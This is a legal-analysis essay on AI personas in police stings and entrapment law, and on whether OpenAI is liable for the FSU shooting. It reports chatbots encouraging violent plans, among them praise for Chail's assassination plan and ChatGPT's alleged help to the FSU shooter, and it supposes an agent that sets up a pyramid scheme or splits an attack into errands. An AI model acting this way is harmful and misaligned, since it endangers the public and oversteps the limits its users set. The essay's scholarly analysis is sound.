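The simplest use of AI in a sting is to alter a photograph. *Conn. Police Use AI to Appear Younger in Online Predator Investigations* (2026) describes a police officer in Bloomfield, Connecticut, who used software to make herself look younger. Police say a 24-year-old man kept chatting with her after she told him she was 14, and asked for pictures. Police in nearby Hartford put three altered images of a detective in an advertisement on a website they suspected of promoting commercial sex, including with minors. Three men replied, the detective told them she was 15, and officers arrested them when they came to a hotel to meet her. In both cases a human officer wrote the messages.

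Massive Blue, a New York company, sells police a product called Overwatch that writes messages to suspects. 404 Media's *This ‘College Protester’ Isn’t Real. It’s an AI-Powered Undercover Bot for Cops* reports, based on public records, that departments near the Mexican border were paying hundreds of thousands of dollars for it. The company's presentations describe "lifelike virtual agents" that talk to suspects by text message and on social media. The intended targets include suspected drug and human traffickers, as well as "college protesters" and "radicalized" political activists.

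Criminal Legal News' *AI Honeypots* explains that the software scans social media for possible suspects and then adopts a persona to approach them. One persona is Jason, a shy 14-year-old boy of Ecuadorian descent. Another, which the company calls a "Honeypot", is a 25-year-old woman from Dearborn, Michigan, whose parents came from Yemen.

The reported results are poor. 404 Media knew of no arrests by the summer of 2024. The sheriff of Pinal County, Arizona, said his office had made none after six months and nearly half a million dollars, though it was following a lead about an arson. Massive Blue refused to say which departments used Overwatch or how many arrests it had produced. People outside the company and its customers therefore cannot tell whether the personas work badly or the police mostly use them to gather information.

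### A decoy on Snapchat

State investigators in New Mexico set up a Snapchat account for an invented 14-year-old called Heather to collect evidence against Snap, the company that owns the app. The state sued Snap in September 2024. According to a report reposted by CapEdge, the account was named "Sexy14Heather" and investigators used AI-generated images for it. Fortune (2024) reported that the decoy exchanged messages with accounts whose names openly referred to child abuse.

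The state's main accusation, in the New Mexico Attorney General's *Plaintiff’s Amended Complaint for Abatement and Civil Penalties*, is that Snap's algorithms study what users look at, recommend other users who share their interests, and "operate to match children with adult predators". A press release from the New Mexico Attorney General (2024) adds that Snap employees recognised in 2022 that a feature called Quick Add was suggesting adult strangers to minors. If that is true, Snap knew what it was arranging, though it did not want the abuse that might follow.

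New Mexico's investigators and Snap disagree about who made first contact. The Star's *Snap seeks to dismiss New Mexico lawsuit over child safety* (2024) reports the investigators' claim that their decoy, Heather, added no friends but quickly received suggestions to add accounts with explicit names. They said that a user with a sexual username added her, and that the app then suggested more than 91 other users, some of them adults looking for sexual content. In its motion to dismiss, Snap (2024) replied that the decoy had searched for that user and added him. Engadget's *Snap calls New Mexico's child safety complaint a 'sensationalist lawsuit'* describes this dispute, and PetaPixel's *Snap Claims New Mexico Sought Child Predators on Snapchat Before Blaming Company* (2024) reports Snap's further claim that the decoy asked the accounts it targeted for encrypted messages.

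Snap is making something like an entrapment argument, although nobody is prosecuting it for a crime. If the decoy approached nobody, the suggestions are strong evidence of what the app suggests to a child who has just joined. If the decoy first sought out an account with a sexual name, they show only that the app offers more of whatever a user has already chosen. That would still be a serious fault when the user is registered as 14, but it would be weaker evidence of what happens to other children. A complete record of the decoy's activity would show which happened.

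### Fifteen

The most detailed recent ruling on decoy conversations concerns human officers. In August 2021, GHOST, a sting unit in Genesee County, Michigan, was working with police in another county when it created a profile on Grindr, an LGBTQ dating app that requires users to be at least 18. The profile gave an age of 18 and had a photo of a 20-year-old officer in which a camera flash hid the officer's face. Aaron Nowicki, a 37-year-old who said he was 30, messaged the decoy and offered to come over.

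The decoy asked Nowicki's age and said he didn't want problems. He mentioned that he would get his driving licence at Halloween and that he was younger than Nowicki. Then he sent a message containing only the number 15. The conversation lasted less than an hour, and officers arrested Nowicki at the door of a hotel room. Nowicki said he had not noticed the number. Police searched his home and devices and found no evidence of interest in children. They also found a certificate from a 2009 course on protecting children from abuse. A jury convicted him.

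In *People of the State of Michigan v Aaron James Nowicki* (2026), issued on 13 August, the Michigan Court of Appeals held that the jury had enough evidence to convict, but that Nowicki's lawyer should have argued entrapment and that the argument had a reasonable chance of success. The court ordered a new trial. On 30 September the same judges issued an opinion that reversed the conviction only conditionally, according to Law360 (2026). They have not found that Nowicki was entrapped, and the trial judge must now hold a hearing on the question. If the police entrapped him, the trial judge must dismiss the case. If they did not, he must be resentenced because the court miscalculated the sentencing guidelines.

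They relied on these features of the operation:

- Nowicki's messages were about a lawful meeting between adults until the decoy brought up age. The decoy therefore turned a legal encounter into a serious crime.
- The decoy only hinted at his age. He misspelled words on purpose to seem younger, and he never explained the number.
- After the hints, the decoy promised sexual favours and asked Nowicki to promise that there would be no trouble, which the judges counted as some pressure.
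- The officers had no particular target and no reason to think that Grindr users were likely to seek out minors.
- Nothing in the procedure checked that whoever replied was ready to commit the offence.

The second feature, ambiguity, is unusual because it doesn't tempt anybody. It matters because in Michigan a person can be guilty of this crime without knowing that the other person is a child, if he should have known or did not take reasonable precautions to find out. A vague hint can therefore lead a careless man to commit a serious crime that he would have refused to commit if the officer had plainly said the persona was a child.

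### Who brings up the crime

The judges in *Nowicki* applied a test that Michigan's Supreme Court had set out two weeks earlier. The case also involved GHOST, which in April 2022 helped place an advertisement on an escort website for a woman supposedly aged 20. A man named Jade replied. The decoy told him she was 15, and he answered that she had to be 16. She insisted that she was 15, and he eventually came to the hotel.

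Justice Noah Hood, writing for six of the seven justices in *People of the State of Michigan v Jayneel Ravindra Jade* (2026), explains that Michigan courts find entrapment if police conduct could have led a hypothetical law-abiding person to commit the offence, or was too reprehensible to tolerate. The defendant's predisposition is not decisive, though it is under the federal test that freed Keith Jacobson. Police may answer a suspect's questions and arrange a meeting, but may not introduce a new crime or make the one he contemplates more serious. The justices sent Jade's case back because the trial judge had not properly considered whether officers had escalated a lesser offence into a more serious one.

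Justice Brian Zahra, dissenting in part, thought that this kind of escalation could not be an inducement. Jade wanted an adult prostitute, so telling him that she was a child made the offer less attractive and did not tempt him to go ahead. Zahra still thought that the officers might have behaved badly enough to fail the second part of the test.

Zahra seems right that a plain statement of age works as a warning and gives most people a reason to leave. His argument doesn't help the officers in *Nowicki*, because a hint doesn't warn a reader who misses it. It also doesn't cover everything a decoy might say. If an officer proposes a robbery to someone who only wanted to buy cannabis, and offers him a large share of the money, the robbery may be much more attractive to him than the cannabis deal.

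Sweetie avoided most of these problems. She was visibly meant to be a small child, so a man who offered her money already knew what he was asking for. The Hartford advertisement was in between, since the pictures suggested a minor and the site was under suspicion, but the men heard her age only when they replied. The Grindr profile concealed the fact that made the meeting a crime.

Programmers could turn these distinctions into rules for a persona. The persona could state its age in a full sentence before anyone suggests a meeting, never be the first to mention a crime, and end the conversation if the other person withdraws. Software might follow such rules more reliably than officers have. In *Jade*, the Genesee officers gave their colleagues no written policies, and the decoy admitted that nobody had trained her to let suspects raise sex first. But a language model told by a department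 to keep suspects talking might do so by making a suggestion that no officer would have approved. If a badly written instruction makes it give its age as a bare "15", it may send the same message to thousands of people.

Police AI personas also create a problem for the definition of entrapment. On Hill and colleagues' account, entrapment requires that an officer, or someone acting for one, plan the act that the target commits. Suppose police tell a persona only to gather information about a student protest group, and the software suggests breaking into a building. A student agrees and does it. No officer planned the break-in, and it is doubtful that a program can plan anything in the sense Hill and colleagues mean. But the student has the same complaint as if an officer had suggested the break-in, and a court that looks at how the state behaved could uphold that complaint.

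In a concurring opinion in *Jade*, Michigan Justice Elizabeth Welch recalled an earlier chief justice's criticism of police who had used an unstable informant, barely supervised him and let him choose targets at random. A department does much the same when it lets software choose whom to approach and what to say, and does not read the conversations.

### Requests that cost nothing to repeat

An officer who keeps asking must give up other work, which limits how long he will pursue one person. Software can send another message for almost nothing. Suppose that someone who would never have looked for the crime has a 2 per cent chance of giving in each time a persona approaches him. If the chances are independent, the probability that he has given in after *n* approaches is 1 − 0.98^*n*, which is 18 per cent after ten approaches and 64 per cent after fifty.

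The real figures would probably be lower, because a person who has refused ten times is likely to be someone who always refuses. But software can change its approach after every refusal and reply at any hour, and a lonely person may come to treat it as a friend. Appeals to a defendant's sympathy as a friend are the first of twelve warning signs that Michigan courts look for.

Elapsed time is a poor measure of this kind of pressure. The agents spent over two years on Jacobson and the decoy spent less than an hour on Nowicki, but a program could send in an afternoon as many letters as Jacobson received in total. Welch suggests asking whether a defendant gave in after token opposition or whether officers kept pursuing him after repeated refusals. For software, a court would have to count refusals across every persona the department used, since one program could write to the same man as Jason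 and then as somebody else. It should probably count unanswered messages too, because most people refuse a stranger online by ignoring him.

Setting limits on the persona before an operation starts would be simpler for a department. A persona that makes one plain offer and accepts the first refusal would pass most of the tests. The Canadian test would still require the police to have a reason for writing to the person.

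### Whom may it write to?

Under *Ahmad*, Canadian officers may call a number on a tip alone, as long as they form a suspicion before making an offer. A persona could do the same, starting with ordinary conversation and making an offer only if the other person gives grounds for suspicion.

That would protect people from entrapment, but police software would hold private conversations with many innocent people. If one person in 200 gives grounds for suspicion, the other 199 have confided in the police without giving any. Entrapment law gives them no remedy, because they have done nothing they could be prosecuted for.

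It is better for a persona to wait for people to write first, but the Grindr profile shows that this isn't always enough. Welch would also look at whether the platform and the profile were likely to attract people who wanted to commit the crime. She was concerned that GHOST seemed to place decoys on lawful LGBTQ dating sites particularly often. Defence lawyers in Chicago made a similar complaint about the invented robberies, and software that scans social media for suspects could single out groups on a much larger scale.

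Protesters are the hardest group to justify targeting. A man who offers money to a ten-year-old has shown what crime he is willing to commit, but a "college protester" is probably doing something lawful. If nobody has specified which crime the police are looking for, a persona cannot wait for the protester to pursue a crime he has already chosen, and it may keep talking until it finds a crime.

### Can a score prove predisposition?

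Software that scans social media might score how likely each person is to offend. Federal prosecutors have to prove predisposition, and for them a score calculated before agents approach anyone has one advantage over the evidence in *Jacobson*, because it cannot be a product of the agents' persuasion. The score loses that advantage if the software updates it with the person's replies to the persona.

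But the score would probably be based on the same kind of clues about tastes and opinions that Justice White found inadequate in Jacobson's case. Combining thousands of them may make predictions more accurate on average without showing what a particular man would have done.

The base rate also matters. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100,000 people use a website and 500 of them are ready to arrange a meeting with a child. Software that performed very well might flag 90 per cent of those 500 and only 2 per cent of everybody else. It would then flag 450 ready people and 1,990 others, so only about 18 per cent of the people it flagged would be ready, which is too few to convict anyone on a flag alone.

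Suppose the persona makes an offer. If it states its age plainly, 60 per cent of the ready people and 1 per cent of the others agree to meet. If it only hints at its age, 15 per cent of the others agree, many because they missed the hint. If it states its age plainly but keeps asking for weeks, 80 per cent of the ready people and 8 per cent of the others agree.

| Who receives the offer | How the persona makes it | Ready people who agree | Others who agree | Share who were ready |
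|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 | Plainly, once | 300 | 995 | 23% |
| Only those flagged | Plainly, once | 270 | 20 | 93% |
| Only those flagged | With a hint | 270 | 299 | 47% |
| Only those flagged | Plainly, for weeks | 360 | 159 | 69% |

The score helps police decide whom to approach, and a plain statement of age then screens out most of the remaining people who are not ready. A department that used a very accurate score but only hinted at age, as the decoy did with Nowicki, would arrest more people who were not ready than people who were. The figures probably make the software look better than it is, because they assume that the unready people it flags are no easier to persuade than the unready people it does not.

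Even at 93 per cent, 20 people would not have sought the crime themselves. Federal law would probably give them no defence, since a single plain offer is not an inducement. That may be right, because they agreed to meet someone who had told them she was a child. Denying a defence is much harder to justify for most of the 299, and a jury would see similar logs for them and for the 270.

A score could matter differently in Michigan, where, under Welch, a defendant's history is relevant if it influenced the officers' behaviour or should have. A high score could likewise help to show that police had a reason for writing to someone, even if it proved nothing about his character. A low score would count against them, because they went ahead after their own software had rated him unlikely to offend.

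### The case for the software

The best argument for these personas is that no real child is in danger. A police lieutenant in Hartford said using photographs of real children would be unethical, and generated images remove the temptation to use them. Personas can also find offenders whose victims are unlikely to go to the police. A child whom strangers abuse by webcam may live thousands of miles from them and not know their names.

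Software can also keep better records than officers have kept. In *Jade*, the decoy spoke by phone with the suspect at the crucial point in the conversation, and nobody recorded the call. In *Nowicki*, the police did not keep the phone they used to create the profile. QBurgh's *Cop Used Fake Grindr Profile and This Torso Picture* reports another GHOST conviction in which police said the account represented a 15-year-old, although the trial transcript shows no explicit acknowledgement of age. An AI persona could save every message, along with the instructions that produced it.

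These records could help defendants as well as prosecutors. Judges who apply Justice Frankfurter's test have had to guess how ordinary people would respond. If a persona had made the same offer to 5,000 people, a court could see how many accepted, how many refused and whether the wording made a difference. The police, like Milgram, would also know roughly how many people their method would sway, so they could no longer claim that the result surprised them.

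### Missing messages and trade secrets

A record helps only if it is complete and the defence can examine it. Criminal Legal News asks whether Overwatch protects its logs against tampering, and whether detectives could leave out some exchanges. A transcript that omitted nine refusals would make a reluctant man look eager. The police might also present a summary written by the software, which could attribute to a suspect something he never said. A defence lawyer would need the original messages, the instructions, the score and the conversations in which the same persona had failed.

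The software will also sometimes talk to victims. A persona posing as an escort to find traffickers may reach someone a trafficker controls, and nobody can be sure how it will respond if she asks for help. An officer reading the messages could break off the operation and send someone to find her, but a department running hundreds of conversations at once may have no officer reading them.

These questions are hard to answer from outside because the vendor and its customers regard secrecy as part of the product. Massive Blue's founder said that disclosing proprietary information could endanger investigations and victims. That may justify withholding the names of current personas from the public, but it does not justify withholding the personas' rules from a judge. When an elected member of the board that oversees Pinal County's spending asked the chief deputy to explain the programme, the deputy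 said he could not go into detail because the information was "essentially trade secrets".

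## The Florida State University shooting: what a chatbot's maker must foresee

ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, replies to whoever writes to it, including some people who already have a crime in mind, whereas a police persona writes to strangers to find out who will commit one. On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two men and wounded at least five people in and around the student union at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Prosecutors have charged Phoenix Ikner, a student there at the time, who has pleaded not guilty.

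One of the men killed was Tiru Chabba, a catering company manager who was visiting the campus that day. His family alleges that Ikner sent ChatGPT thousands of messages before the attack. According to *ChatGPT encouraged FSU shooter, victim’s family alleges in new lawsuit* (Gold, 2026), they say that the chatbot explained how to operate weapons, advised him when the campus would be busiest, "provided what he viewed as encouragement in his delusion", accepted his view of things and asked follow-up questions to keep him talking. EIN Presswire's *LAWSUIT* (2026) quotes their claim that the messages together "would have led any thinking human to conclude" that he was about to harm people. They argue that ChatGPT either failed to see what the messages meant together or was never properly designed to recognise the threat.

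OpenAI replies that ChatGPT gave factual answers from information anyone could find on the internet and did not encourage anything illegal or harmful. The messages should show whether the chatbot went beyond facts. It will be harder to decide whether someone reading them at the time should have seen the attack coming, because anyone who reads them now knows that it happened.

### The proceedings

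In April 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, began investigating whether OpenAI was criminally responsible for the shooting. The state sued the company that summer, and in late September Uthmeier asked for an emergency order to stop it from developing models, according to Bonifacic's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* (2026).

Chabba's widow, Vandana Joshi, filed a federal suit on 10 May against OpenAI, several related companies and Ikner. Her claims include wrongful death, gross negligence, product liability and failure to warn. In August Reese Gourley, who survived the shooting, also sued OpenAI (Cross 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*). The defendants in that suit include more than a dozen affiliated companies (Sutton 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

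OpenAI has asked the federal court to dismiss these suits. In September it argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the attack (Curley (2026), *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October it sought to dismiss three suits together. Its arguments included that chatbots are not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime, and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field (2026), *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The victims then amended their claims, and in late November OpenAI told the court that established law still did not recognise them (Mathur-Ashton (2026), *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes another dispute, over whether the constitutional right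 to free speech protects the company.

Ikner's trial has been moved from October 2026 to June 2027. His lawyers have asked the state for everything it has gathered about ChatGPT, including anything that might help him on guilt or on the sentence, according to WTXL's *Accused FSU shooter Phoenix Ikner appears in court for motion hearing*. Florida plans to seek the death penalty, but the more strongly its lawyers argue in the civil suit that a chatbot pushed Ikner towards the attack, the more they help his lawyers argue that he does not deserve to die. Florida can consistently hold both positions, since one party's blame does not reduce another's. But jurors may still divide the blame, as Milgram asked his volunteers to do.

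### What OpenAI knew in Canada

In February 2026 a shooter in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people, six of them children, and then died by suicide. In April, seven families of victims of the school shooting sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that the company and ChatGPT were complicit. Gold reports that OpenAI's staff had flagged the shooter's account internally, but the company did not alert the authorities. Altman apologised to the community for that failure in April.

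The Canadian families therefore have evidence, which the Florida victims may lack, that people at the company had noticed this particular user. This does not show that those people expected a killing, since staff may flag an account because its messages break the company's rules without believing that the user will act on them. Much will depend on what the staff read, what they concluded and who decided not to call the police.

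OpenAI has since said that when its internal system flags an account, a human reviewer checks whether the authorities need to know. This should give the company more knowledge about particular users, beyond what it knows about its users in general, and make it harder for OpenAI to say that it could not have known.

### Answering someone who already has a plan

Wilson lifted a burglar through a window, postal inspectors wrote to Keith Jacobson for more than two years, and Meituan set deadlines that riders could not meet lawfully. If the allegations are right, OpenAI did nothing like this to Ikner. He started the conversation with his purpose already in mind, and the chatbot answered him. OpenAI's position is closest to that of a shopkeeper whose customer turns out to be a burglar.

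A shopkeeper, however, sees the burglar for only a few minutes, and bolt cutters cannot encourage his plan, whereas chatbots have encouraged users' plans. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who in 2021 told a companion chatbot that he was an assassin and meant to kill the Queen. It replied that it was impressed, that his purpose was "very wise" and that he could do it. Police arrested him with a crossbow in the grounds of a royal residence. According to Krook, the judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for the crime.

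Chail, too, supplied the purpose himself. But encouragement can keep a person to a plan he might have dropped, and very little encouragement is enough in English law. Krook cites an appeal ruling that if a man tells a husband that he is going to kill the husband's wife, and the husband answers "oh goody", the husband has encouraged him. The Florida dispute over whether ChatGPT merely supplied facts therefore matters. A list of busy times on campus is like the bolt cutters, while praise for the plan would bring the chatbot's contribution close to procuring.

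### Could it have predicted the attack?

Only someone who foresees a wrong can be its arranger, and by the Florida family's own account nobody foresaw this shooting. A chatbot produces text likely to suit the conversation, and it can answer a question about crowds without estimating the chance that the person asking will shoot into a crowd.

Suppose someone had prompted the same model with Ikner's messages to estimate how likely their writer was to attack people, and the output was "very likely". This would show that the evidence was there, but not that anyone had drawn the conclusion. Similarly, a doctor who never looks at an X-ray does not know about the fracture in it, though we may still blame her if looking was her job. A company whose system could have predicted an attack but did not is therefore not an arranger, though it may have been careless.

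The answer changes if some part of the system made the prediction, as Meta's fraud software did about its advertisers. If safety software had rated Ikner's messages as probable plans for violence and OpenAI had let the conversation continue, the company, like Meta, would have gone on helping someone it had been warned about. It would still not have wanted anyone to die, and its best defence would be that the software gave the same warning about thousands of harmless people.

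### Three obstacles to calling the company an accomplice

An accomplice must have a guilty state of mind, and the law does not recognize software as having one. Anirban Mukherjee and Hannah Chang, two business scholars, explain in *Operational Agency* (2026) that American law treats an AI system as property, so nobody can sue or prosecute it. After an Uber self-driving test car killed someone in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and charged the safety driver instead. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

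A prosecutor who wants to convict OpenAI must therefore find the guilty mind among its people. American courts sometimes add together what different employees know and treat the total as the company's knowledge. That approach might help a prosecutor in a case like Tumbler Ridge, where staff flagged the account. It would not help in Florida if no employee ever read Ikner's messages, unless a court also treated whatever the software had processed as the company's knowledge.

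The maker's knowledge is also general. By April 2025 OpenAI had reason to expect that somebody would use ChatGPT to plan an attack, because a soldier had done so before blowing up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel that January. Krook also describes tests published in 2026, in which researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN posed as people planning violence. Eight of ten chatbots helped them in more than half of their responses. But a maker can know that some user will attack someone without knowing which user, and in *Taamneh* the Supreme Court held that Twitter's knowledge that terrorists used its service was not enough to make it liable for a massacre.

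The obstacle is lower for a chatbot than for a social network because, if the family is right, the evidence against Ikner was in one long conversation with the company's own chatbot. But even specific knowledge may not be enough for liability. Cox won its case although the music companies said it knew which customers were copying illegally. A court that required purpose could excuse OpenAI for the same reason, since nobody suggests that it wanted the shooting.

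Finally, the gunman made his own choice, which on Hart and Honoré's theory is an intervening free act. The family's claim that ChatGPT inflamed his delusions weakens this obstacle, since a deluded man chooses less freely. Krook expects developers to use the intervening act as a defence when a user has jailbroken a model, or tricked it into ignoring its safety rules. He would allow the defence only if the trick was sophisticated and the developer had taken adequate precautions. The company would have no such defence if the chatbot simply accepted the gunman's framing, as Chabba's family says it did.

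### Negligence and defective design

A negligence claim avoids most of these obstacles because it depends on what a reasonable company would have done, not on what this one knew or wanted. American courts often hold a careless defendant liable for somebody else's crime when the risk of that crime made the conduct careless. For example, a landlord who doesn't fix a broken front door lock may have to compensate a tenant whom an intruder attacks.

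OpenAI's first reply is that it had no duty to warn anyone. People do not usually have a legal duty to protect strangers from third parties, but there are exceptions. In 1976 California's highest court held that a psychotherapist who should realise that a patient is dangerous must take reasonable steps to protect the likely victim. Not every state has followed that ruling, and a therapist, unlike a chatbot's maker, knows the patient and is trained to judge the danger. But people do confide in chatbots, and a company that designs one to keep them talking has less reason to complain about hearing their plans.

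If there is a duty, the next question is what care requires. Judge Learned Hand, who also wrote the purpose test for accomplices, suggested that someone is careless not to take a precaution if its burden is less than the expected harm it would prevent, or B < P × L, where B is the burden, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 million people use a chatbot in a year and ten of them are planning an attack. Software flags nine of the ten, and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the other users. Reviewers then have about 10,000 conversations to read, and fewer than one in 1,000 comes from someone planning an attack. At $100 each, the reviews cost about $1 million a year. American regulators commonly value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so the reviews would be worth paying for even if they saved only one life every ten years.

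Human review would also let strangers read 10,000 private conversations, nearly all from people who would never hurt anyone, such as crime novelists and frightened teenagers. If reviewers called the police whenever they were unsure, some of those people would open their doors to armed officers. This supports a high threshold for calling the police, but it is a weaker objection to programming the chatbot to stop helping when a conversation turns to killing people. That needs no human reader, and its main drawback is that the chatbot will refuse some innocent requests.

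A company could also argue that it took the same precautions as its competitors. In English law, professionals have a defence if they followed a practice that a responsible body of their peers accepts and that withstands logical analysis. Hand thought a whole industry might be too slow to adopt precautions, and the tests of ten chatbots suggest the chatbot industry may have been.

Treating ChatGPT as a defective product would shift attention from the company's conduct to the product itself. Mukherjee and Chang explain that American courts have often refused to call software a product, because it supplies information and ideas instead of a physical thing. But in May 2025, a federal judge in another Florida district refused to dismiss a product claim against Character Technologies, the maker of a companion chatbot. The judge distinguished what the chatbot said from how the company had designed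 it, including its addictive feedback loops and lack of age checks. She also declined, at that early stage, to hold that its output was protected speech.

The Chabba family's claim that OpenAI built a system to keep Ikner engaged fits this distinction, but its complaint about facts on weapons looks more like one about content. The family would usually also have to describe a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the danger.

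| Route | What OpenAI must have known or wanted | What it must have contributed | A strong reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complicity | The gunman's plan, and under many tests it must have wanted the plan to succeed | Any real help or encouragement | Nobody at the company knew of the plan |
| Negligence | Nothing, if a reasonable company would have foreseen the danger | The deaths would not have happened without its carelessness | It had no duty to warn and could not have known |
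| Defective design | Nothing, if the danger was foreseeable | The deaths would not have happened without the defect | ChatGPT is not a product |

Claims of negligence and defective design require less proof of OpenAI's state of mind than accomplice liability does, but more proof of its contribution. An accomplice's help need not have changed the outcome, but in a negligence case OpenAI can argue that the attack would have happened anyway, since a student can work out for himself when the student union is crowded. Chabba's family could answer with evidence that the conversations strengthened the shooter's resolve or changed the time and place of the attack, which would be enough if Chabba would otherwise have survived.

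### When software hires the people

Krook, a legal scholar at the University of Antwerp, imagines the reverse, in which the software makes the plan and people carry it out. An AI agent with a user's credit card can already hire people through online platforms. One such platform, RentAHuman, exists for this purpose, and an early posting there was for someone to hand a cold Pepsi to a man at a door in Barcelona.

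Krook's more alarming example is a terrorist attack divided into errands. An AI agent hires one person to buy fertiliser, another to buy a backpack, and others to rent storage space, find out where a big sporting event will be and buy tickets. Each errand is legal, and each person knows only about their own. In law, these people would be innocent agents, and the crime would be attributed to whoever used them. A user who ordered the attack is guilty. But suppose a user asks an agent only to "make me lots of money", and it sets up an illegal pyramid scheme. The user did not intend the crime, the developer did not foresee it, the workers did not know about it, and the agent has no guilty mind in law.

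Krook considers five situations, including anonymous users, groups of users and teams of agents. For each, he asks whether the user, the agent, the developer and the hired worker would be liable. Of his 20 answers, one is a clear yes, ten depend on knowledge, intention or negligence, and nine are no.

This count exaggerates the problem. Five of the nine are the AI agent itself, which Krook does not think the law should punish anyway, and justice does not require all four parties to be guilty of each crime. Counting the situations in which nobody might be liable would be more useful. In his analysis there are four, all except the one where a known user deliberately orders the crime. The gap is real, but it has more to do with accidents, ignorance and missing evidence than with people who deliberately plan crimes.

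Krook's account of English law is also out of date in places. Citing *Chan Wing-Siu*, he says that a user who orders one crime may be guilty of a larger one of the same kind if the user foresaw it as possible, but the Supreme Court abandoned that rule in *Jogee*. He also says that helpers are generally immune if the crime never happens, but a helper can be guilty under section 45 of the Serious Crime Act even if nobody commits the crime.

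Krook's remedies include an offence of knowingly bypassing a model's safety rules, strict liability for users and workers where a risk is common knowledge, and strict liability for developers whose systems cause large-scale harm, which he compares to the rules on chemical spills. Strict liability requires no fault, which suits a company that can test its system and spread the cost of accidents. It suits workers badly. Someone who buys a backpack for a stranger has done nothing wrong, and he is innocent in law precisely because of his ignorance. Krook's alternative for workers, a duty to make reasonable checks before accepting suspicious jobs, is fairer, but if an agent divides a plan well, none of the jobs will look suspicious.

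### Using the software as evidence against its makers

Mukherjee and Chang want courts to treat the way software works as evidence about the people behind it, without making the software itself liable. In their example, a user asks a program for a report on market trends, and it creates other programs that copy huge amounts of copyrighted material. The user gave a lawful instruction and the developer sold a general-purpose tool, so each can blame the software's independence.

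They propose that courts examine three features of the system:

- **What it pursues.** The goals that developers set in training stand in for intention. A system built to evade copyright protection points to an intention to infringe, while one built to maximise engagement "at all costs" suggests recklessness or negligence.
- **What it can predict.** Risk scores and logged warnings stand in for foresight. A developer whose own system flagged a danger cannot claim that it was unforeseeable.
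- **How it limits harm.** Filters, testing and human supervision show how much care the developer took.

They then draw a graph of the people, organisations and programs involved, and use these features to judge how much each human choice mattered. In the Florida suits, this method would direct the court to useful documents, such as those showing the targets OpenAI trained ChatGPT to meet, any risk scores for Ikner's messages and the results of safety tests before the attack.

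The first feature is the least reliable. A developer chooses the training target, but a large model can learn habits that nobody chose, so a harmful habit may be evidence of poor control rather than a harmful aim. The second feature can attribute too much foresight to developers. Mukherjee and Chang suggest that developers should answer for risks reflected in their training data, but a model trained on much of the internet has processed accounts of nearly every known crime. If that counted as foresight, its developer would have foreseen nearly all of them, and this is the kind of general knowledge that was not enough for liability in *Taamneh*.

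A rule based on logged predictions also rewards a company for not logging any. Their third feature partly answers this, since a court could treat the failure to monitor as a lack of care. But that argument only supports a claim of negligence. Complicity requires actual knowledge or purpose, so it is not enough that the company should have known. They also acknowledge that their three features do not establish that the system caused the harm, which may be the hardest thing for the Florida families to prove.

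### Should the system itself answer?

Whether software can foresee or intend a wrong depends partly on how much those words require. A program that estimates a 90 per cent chance of fraud has foresight in the sense that matters for planning, whether or not it experiences anything. We can likewise test for intention by asking whether the plan would have failed without the wrong. The agent that built the pyramid scheme needed recruits to hand over their money, so by that test the fraud was a means, not a side effect. On the family's account, ChatGPT's answers to Ikner served no plan that needed a shooting.

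The argument for treating such a system as responsible is that it does much of what we blame people for. It could have chosen a lawful way to make money, and it might have been able to explain why the scheme was wrong. The law already treats companies as persons, although they have no minds, and it can grant an entity some legal powers without granting others. Mukherjee and Chang describe one proposal to treat advanced AI systems like limited companies that must carry insurance. Victims could then sue the system even when no human was at fault, and developers would be personally liable only for outrageous conduct.

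The main objection to that proposal is to its last part. Paharia and colleagues found that people judge a company more leniently when it acts through another company, and a legally responsible chatbot would be an intermediary that its maker had designed. Making the chatbot liable would probably also limit what its maker owed, as company law limits what shareholders owe. Critics expect responsibility to shift from humans to such "electronic persons", which could not bear it. Idaho and Utah have already passed laws against AI personhood.

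It is also unclear what a court would punish. Krook points out that if it punished a single conversation, the user could open another, and if it punished the whole model, it would also penalise millions of harmless conversations. He adds that software feels no guilt. Deterrence does not require guilt, though, since a system that took penalties into account might act to avoid them. On that basis, Elina Nerantzi and Giovanni Sartor, whom he quotes, have suggested a separate system of penalties for AI agents. But if a model behaves badly, its developers can retrain it or switch it off without a trial. This protects the public, as repairing a brake does, without anyone having to decide whether the model deserved it.

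If software owns nothing, compensation for its victims still has to come from money that its maker, its users or an insurer has set aside. If the law let Chabba's family sue ChatGPT instead of OpenAI, the company could decide in advance how much a death could cost it, unless legislators fixed the sum to be set aside.
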